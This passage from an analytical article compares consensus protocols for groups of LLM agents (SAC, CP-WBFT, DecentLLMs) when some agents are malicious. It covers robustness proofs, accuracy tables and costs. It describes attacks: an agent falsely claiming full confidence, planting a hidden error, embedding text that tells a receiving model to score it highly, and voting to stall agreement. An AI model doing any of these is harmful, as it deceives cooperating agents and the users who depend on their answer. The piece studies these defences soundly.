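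In a complete graph of seven agents, every agent is connected to every other, so each member of a group of s agents has 7 − s neighbours outside the group. If two groups have no members in common, at least one of them has three or fewer members, and each of those members has at least four neighbours outside the group. The network is therefore 4-robust. It isn't 5-robust, because the agents can be split into a group of three and a group of four, whose members have only four and three outside neighbours respectively.

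Since F + 1 can be at most four, F can be at most three. Four of the seven agents from the introduction have wrong answers, which is more than SAC is designed to handle, even when every agent is connected to every other.

A star is only 1-robust. If each of the two groups is a single leaf, each leaf has only one neighbour outside its group. A chain is also only 1-robust, because the same is true of its two end agents. In both networks F has to be zero, so SAC's conditions do not allow even one unreliable agent.

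A network can reach a given level of robustness without connecting every pair of agents. Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage over DecentLLMs, in which every worker must connect to every evaluator. They also tested sparser 4-robust networks.

### What SAC's two properties guarantee

Lee and colleagues state two properties of SAC in an (F + 1)-robust network where no reliable agent has more than F unreliable neighbours.

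The first property is that every answer an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score the agent gave to any reliable agent's answer. If an unreliable answer with a lower score had survived, the agent would have dropped F answers that scored no higher. Those would all have to be unreliable too, so the agent would have more unreliable neighbours than the F allowed.

This argument works only for a reliable agent. Suppose a weak agent scores its own answer at 0.1, a malicious answer at 0.2 and the reliable answers at 0.6 or more. No neighbour's answer scores below 0.1, so the weak agent keeps them all, including the malicious one.

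The second property is that at least one agent can always reach all the others, directly or through agents that pass its information on, even after agents drop neighbours. But this agent may be dishonest, or its answer may be wrong.

Neither property protects the group from a convincing wrong answer, because the scores are only a model's opinions. Suppose four agents are reliable, three are malicious and F is three. Agent 1 scores the three malicious answers higher than its own, and scores the other three reliable answers slightly lower than its own. It then drops those three reliable answers and reads only the malicious ones. If the other reliable agents do the same, both properties still hold, even though no reliable agent takes another's answer into account.

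*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) calls this kind of failure an epistemic fault, meaning that an agent follows the protocol correctly but endorses an invalid result because it reasoned incorrectly. Making the network more robust doesn't prevent such faults.

SAC also doesn't guarantee a common final answer. After T rounds, each agent has the answer it last wrote. SAC takes its filter from classical algorithms in which agents average the numbers left after filtering, and repeated averaging brings their values together. A language model can't average seven written answers like numbers, and SAC's prompt allows an agent to keep its own answer in every round.

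In one test, honest agents often ended up with different answers. On 100 competition mathematics problems, with all agents connected, the strong agents were right on 78% after six rounds and the weak ones on 34%. Agents that agree on an answer are either all right or all wrong, so the honest agents must have disagreed on at least 44 problems.

### When one agent falsely claims full confidence

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven, usually with four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one malicious agent. The malicious agent sent a stored answer that a weak model had given to a different question, and claimed a confidence of 1. Each group exchanged answers for six rounds. The following results are for complete graphs and give the share of all seven agents that were right before and after the exchange:

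| Test | Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense170k | 30 | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH, level 4 | 100 | GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 | 30 | GPT-5.6-sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

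The malicious agent counts as one of the seven, so the share can't exceed 85.7% if that agent is always wrong. On the common-sense questions, the final 14.3% means CP-WBFT's honest agents were right on only about five of the 30. With SAC, a majority vote on the final answers was right on 25.

The collapse of CP-WBFT is far too large to be due to chance, even with 30 questions, and it also occurred on the larger sets. One lie about confidence can ruin the prompt version. The attack would not work the same way against the hidden version if the operator measured confidence directly.

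SAC's constant 69.5% is less reliable than it looks, because accuracy varied between rounds. On the same questions, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 83% to 67% after the first round and was 70% after the fifth. If the group had stopped after either round, about 62% of the agents would have been right.

The attack was also easy for SAC to resist. Its agents ignore claims of confidence, and a model that has just solved the problem will usually detect that an answer belongs to a different question. A malicious agent could instead write a plausible solution with one hidden error, or include text telling the receiving agent's model to score it highly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack and only groups of seven and nine. They also warn that an overconfident agent may give low scores to correct neighbours and discard them.

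### Whether the exchange improves the answers

SAC seems better at preserving good answers than at producing better ones. On the level 4 problems, a single strong agent answered 81% correctly before the exchange, and the majority of the whole group answered 80% correctly after it. On MATH-500, the strong agents improved from 68% to 72%, and the majority answered 74.4% correctly. Lee and colleagues compared SAC only with CP-WBFT, so it is unclear how much of this gain would have come from a plain vote on the first answers.

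On HMMT-25, a set of very hard competition problems, SAC can be compared with a plain vote. The group had four honest agents, all using GPT-5.6-sol, and three malicious ones. Before the exchange, all four honest agents were right on every problem, so a vote would have been four to three for the correct answer each time, for a score of 100%. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right on 93.3% of the problems, so the honest agents did worse than if they had not read their neighbours' answers.

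The exchange also takes many model calls. With n agents and T rounds, Lee and colleagues give the total as

n(1 + 2T),

because each agent makes one call to write its first answer and then two calls per round, one to score and one to revise. Seven agents and six rounds need 7 × 13 = 91 calls, compared with 14 calls for DecentLLMs with seven workers and seven evaluators.

This formula assumes that an agent scores all the answers in one call, but the scoring prompt in the paper's appendix contains only one answer. If an agent in a complete graph of seven used that prompt for its own answer and for each of its six neighbours' answers, it would make seven scoring calls and one revision call per round. The total would be 7 × (1 + 6 × 8) = 343 calls.

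The rounds also have to run one after another. If writing or revising an answer takes 60 seconds and scoring takes 30, as in the earlier comparison of designs, SAC takes 60 + 6 × 90 = 600 seconds, whereas DecentLLMs takes 90. If a neighbour is silent, agents could have to wait for a deadline to pass in every round, unless they stop waiting for that neighbour after the first.

### When the models run the agreement themselves

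In SAC, ordinary code still passes the messages on and drops the lowest scores. Berdoz and colleagues left more to the models, including the decision to stop. Only 41.6% of their runs without malicious agents succeeded.

Each run had a limit of 50 rounds. Each agent called its model twice per round, once to make a proposal and once to vote on stopping, so a group of eight that reached the limit without agreeing made 800 calls.

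The rule for stopping probably explains some of the timeouts. The group stopped only if at least two-thirds of all agents voted to stop. The malicious agents counted toward that total, and their prompt told them that voting to continue was usually best. With eight honest agents and four malicious ones, the group needed eight votes out of twelve. If the malicious agents never voted to stop, a single honest agent that didn't vote to stop could keep the group going, even when all eight held the same number. With only one malicious agent, the group needed six votes out of nine, so it could stop even if two honest agents didn't vote to.

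A simple program would have solved the task when no agents were malicious. Every agent sends its starting number to the others, and all adopt the smallest. They agree after one exchange, and the result is valid because it is one of the starting numbers. The honest agents would agree even with malicious agents in the group, because the attackers in Berdoz and colleagues' study had to send everyone the same message. But the smallest number might then come from an attacker, so the result might not be valid.

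Anand and Pappas's experiments suggest that code can help even when no agent lies. They ran their filter as if there were six malicious agents when there were none, two or four. With the filter, the 15 honest agents agreed in all ten runs in each case. Without it, they agreed in six, three and two runs out of ten, respectively. With no malicious agents, there were no lies to remove, so the filter probably helped by giving a small model a narrower range of numbers to choose from.

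### Stronger models agree more often

Both number games used small models, and more capable ones have done considerably better at similar tasks.

*AgentsNet* (2025) tested ten models on coordination tasks in networks and gave partial credit for incomplete solutions. On the consensus task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.00 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.99, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.69 and Llama 4 Scout 0.67. The gap was wider when the agents had to elect a leader. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.00 on that task and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.19.

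How large a group can agree also depends on the model. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes a 2026 study by De Marzo and colleagues, in which the limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and around 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest they tried.

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, made the task harder by giving the agents different preferences. In each game, 36 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half would earn £0.20 if the group chose red and £0.15 if it chose blue, and the other half had the reverse payoffs. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 agents chose the same colour. Agents could see only their neighbours' choices.

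Groups using six open models with 3 billion to more than 100 billion parameters reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. Groups using GPT-5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180, or 71%. Jones and colleagues attribute the difference partly to GPT-5.6-sol sticking to its own position less and following the majority of its neighbours more.

The network still mattered for the strongest model, GPT-5.6-sol. It never reached consensus in the 30 games where the 36 agents formed nine tight clusters of four and couldn't send messages. In its other games, its success rate was 86%. Agents in such clusters have hardly any neighbours outside them, which is the weakness r-robustness is meant to exclude.

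Berdoz and colleagues' figure of 41.6% is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do when all agents cooperate. But none of these later games included malicious agents. Following the majority helps honest agents agree, but it could also make them easier to mislead if most of their neighbours are malicious.

### Leaving the agreement to code

The failures in Berdoz and colleagues' experiments don't contradict the case for DecentLLMs, because the two give the models different jobs:

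| Design | What the models do | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues' game | propose numbers and vote on when to stop | counts the votes to stop |
| SAC | write, score and revise answers | drops the answers with the lowest scores |
| CP-WBFT, prompt version | write answers and state their confidence | compares confidences and selects the group's answer |
| DecentLLMs | write and score answers | combines the scores and selects the group's answer |

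In the number game, the group fails if one honest model keeps proposing a different number. A model can't prevent agreement this way in DecentLLMs, because the evaluators' code calculates the result from a shared table of scores.

If CP-WBFT's agents are to carry out step 3 themselves, they need a broadcast protocol like the one in DecentLLMs. Otherwise, a malicious agent could claim full confidence in B to some agents and in D to others, and the two groups might reach different results.

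However, code cannot correct the inputs it receives from the models. CP-WBFT's selection rule can run as intended and still pick the answer of an agent that deliberately misreports its confidence.

SAC leaves the last step to the models, so it needs an extra procedure to produce a single reply. The agents could send their final answers to the user, who would accept the most common one, but this works only for answers that can be counted.
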